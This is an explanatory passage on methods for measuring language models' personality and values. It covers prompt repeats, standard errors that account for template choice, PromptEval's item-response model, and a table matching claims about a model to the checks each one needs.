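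*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) also recommends a pilot. An earlier version gave fixed numbers of repeats for studies of which brands models recommend, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers because they came from synthetic data. With five runs, the corrected coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions and 0.27 for five versions of one question. The coefficient depends heavily on how much the items compared differ, so a test that easily separates very different models may fail to separate similar ones. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) once included a projection about dividing a budget between repeats and prompts, but Żatuchin removed it, partly because it rested on only three repeated prompts.

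Repeating a prompt is still useful for checking claims about single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and only 70.5% of the answers matched. Averages over 35 repeated items were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 between the two sets.

### How precise is the result?

Repeats can also make a result look more precise than it is. If a model answers 60 items 20 times each, the researcher has 1,200 answers but still only 60 items. According to Didenko and colleagues, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Treating all the answers as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of:

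$$\sqrt{1 + \rho\,(n - 1)}$$

Here n is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. With 20 repeats, the factor is 3.2 if ρ is 0.5 and 4.5 if the model gives the same answer every time (ρ = 1).

Miller also warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness. Suppose a model agrees with one item 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it would always agree with the first and never with the second, so a 20-point difference would look like a 100-point difference.

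A standard error calculated across questions leaves out the variation caused by the choice of prompt template. In two of Messing's applications, which used language models to judge safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of prompt and judge. Adding questions shrinks the usual standard error without reducing the effect of the prompt, so a larger study can produce a wrong result that looks more precise.

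### Testing many templates cheaply

The full design requires 5,760 answers per model, because it presents 60 items in two directions, with eight templates, with and without a neutral option, and runs each combination three times.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a way to test many templates without asking every question in each one. Their method, PromptEval, spreads a limited number of questions evenly over the templates and predicts the missing results. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers question j correctly with template i is:

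$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

θ_i is higher for templates that help the model, and β_j is higher for harder questions. If θ_i is 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. The software estimates these numbers from the answers it has, fills in the rest of the grid and calculates a score for every template.

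PromptEval estimates the distribution of a model's scores across prompt templates, so a researcher can report the score for a typical template and for the worst 5%. For 100 templates on MMLU, it estimated this distribution well with as many answers as two ordinary tests, or 2% of the answers needed to test every template on every question. Didenko and colleagues report that the best and worst templates differed by about 10 points on average within a subject, but that the ranking of models hardly changed between templates when scores were averaged over all subjects. Mizrahi and colleagues found very unstable rankings, but on single tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

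A researcher could use PromptEval for a personality test by scoring whether the model agrees with each item instead of whether it answers correctly. The simple version of PromptEval assumes that a template shifts every item in the same direction. That suits a template that encourages agreement, but not one that makes the model seem more extraverted, because such a template would raise agreement with forward-keyed items and lower it with reverse-keyed ones. Fitting the two kinds of item separately would avoid this problem.

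### Matching the checks to the claim

| Claim about the model | Checks it needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave this answer to this prompt | A record of the prompt, reply, settings, model version and date | The scoring software misread the reply |
| Usually gives this answer to this prompt | Repeated runs at the normal temperature | The runs disagree |
| Gives this answer in any format | All option orders or a balanced set; several labels, separators and templates | A high conflict rate |
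| Scores as extraverted on this test | Format checks, balanced keying and a neutral option | It agrees with opposite statements, or some templates put it below the midpoint |
| Ranks above that model | The same items and formats for both models; a margin of error that covers items and templates | The order changes between templates |
| Prefers X to Y | Both orders, with and without a neutral option, and different amounts of X and Y | The preference appears only when the model has to choose |
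| Behaves in an extraverted way | Several realistic tasks, with predictions made in advance | The score doesn't predict what the model does |
| Holds this value | All the relevant checks above, plus agreement between different methods, audiences and roles | The value appears only in tests that openly ask about it |

A ranking doesn't always need more evidence than a score. GYROval's rankings, for example, were steadier than its scores.

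A narrower claim can make a check unnecessary. If a company always uses a model with the same template, it can test only that template, as long as it doesn't claim that the result holds for other templates.

G compares models with one another, so claims about a single model need a different calculation. A researcher can check whether the model's score stays on the same side of a fixed threshold, such as the midpoint, in every template.

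### What the checks can't settle

An average across templates can hide reversals in a model's answers, just as averaging the two option orders made the "always B" model look neutral. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues found that YandexGPT and GigaChat gave individualist answers in some scenarios and collectivist answers in others, so their averages looked moderate. Researchers should therefore publish the score for each template and the conflict rate along with the average.

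Estimates of the variances can be very imprecise. In Kishore's worked example with simulated data, three models score 120 short texts, and the 95% interval for the variance between the models' average scores runs from 0.02 to 4.14. A study of three or four chatbots can't measure the differences between models well, however many items and templates it uses.

Passing every format check doesn't establish validity either. Kishore built a bias toward longer texts into simulated models. Averaged over four prompts and three models, their scores had a G of 0.93 and agreed well with simulated human raters' scores. The bias showed only when Kishore tested for length directly. Similarly, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) concludes from a study of essay scoring that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A model taking a personality test could likewise pass every format check by describing itself flatteringly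 in every format.

Researchers also disagree about which changes preserve meaning. Kishore treats a new output format or role description as harmless if two experts agree that the versions are equivalent. Messing requires the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay fixed, because changing them may change what the test measures. Changing the role description is especially doubtful in tests of personality and values, since a model may reasonably answer differently as a hiring manager than as a job applicant.

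Even paraphrases can contain errors. When Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, human checkers rejected 10% for one set of tasks and 16% for another. Using only near-identical paraphrases would avoid such errors but make a model look more stable than it is.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compared the variation in a model's survey answers over 30 prompts with the differences between models. Didenko and colleagues report that for the least stable question, the ratio of noise to differences between models fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when Nguyen and Ahmad replaced a paraphrase with the original survey wording. Some of the apparent instability may therefore have come from the paraphrase. But models may have seen the original wording in training, so their steadier answers could partly reflect memorization.

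Researchers also disagree about how strict to be about invariance when measuring people. Welzel's team, whose work on emancipative values GYROval builds on, argues that requiring strict invariance is too restrictive for comparing countries. Meuleman's team replies that ignoring violations leads to wrong conclusions. Researchers can't use a statistical test to decide which prompts are versions of the same question, so they have to publish the prompts and defend their judgement.
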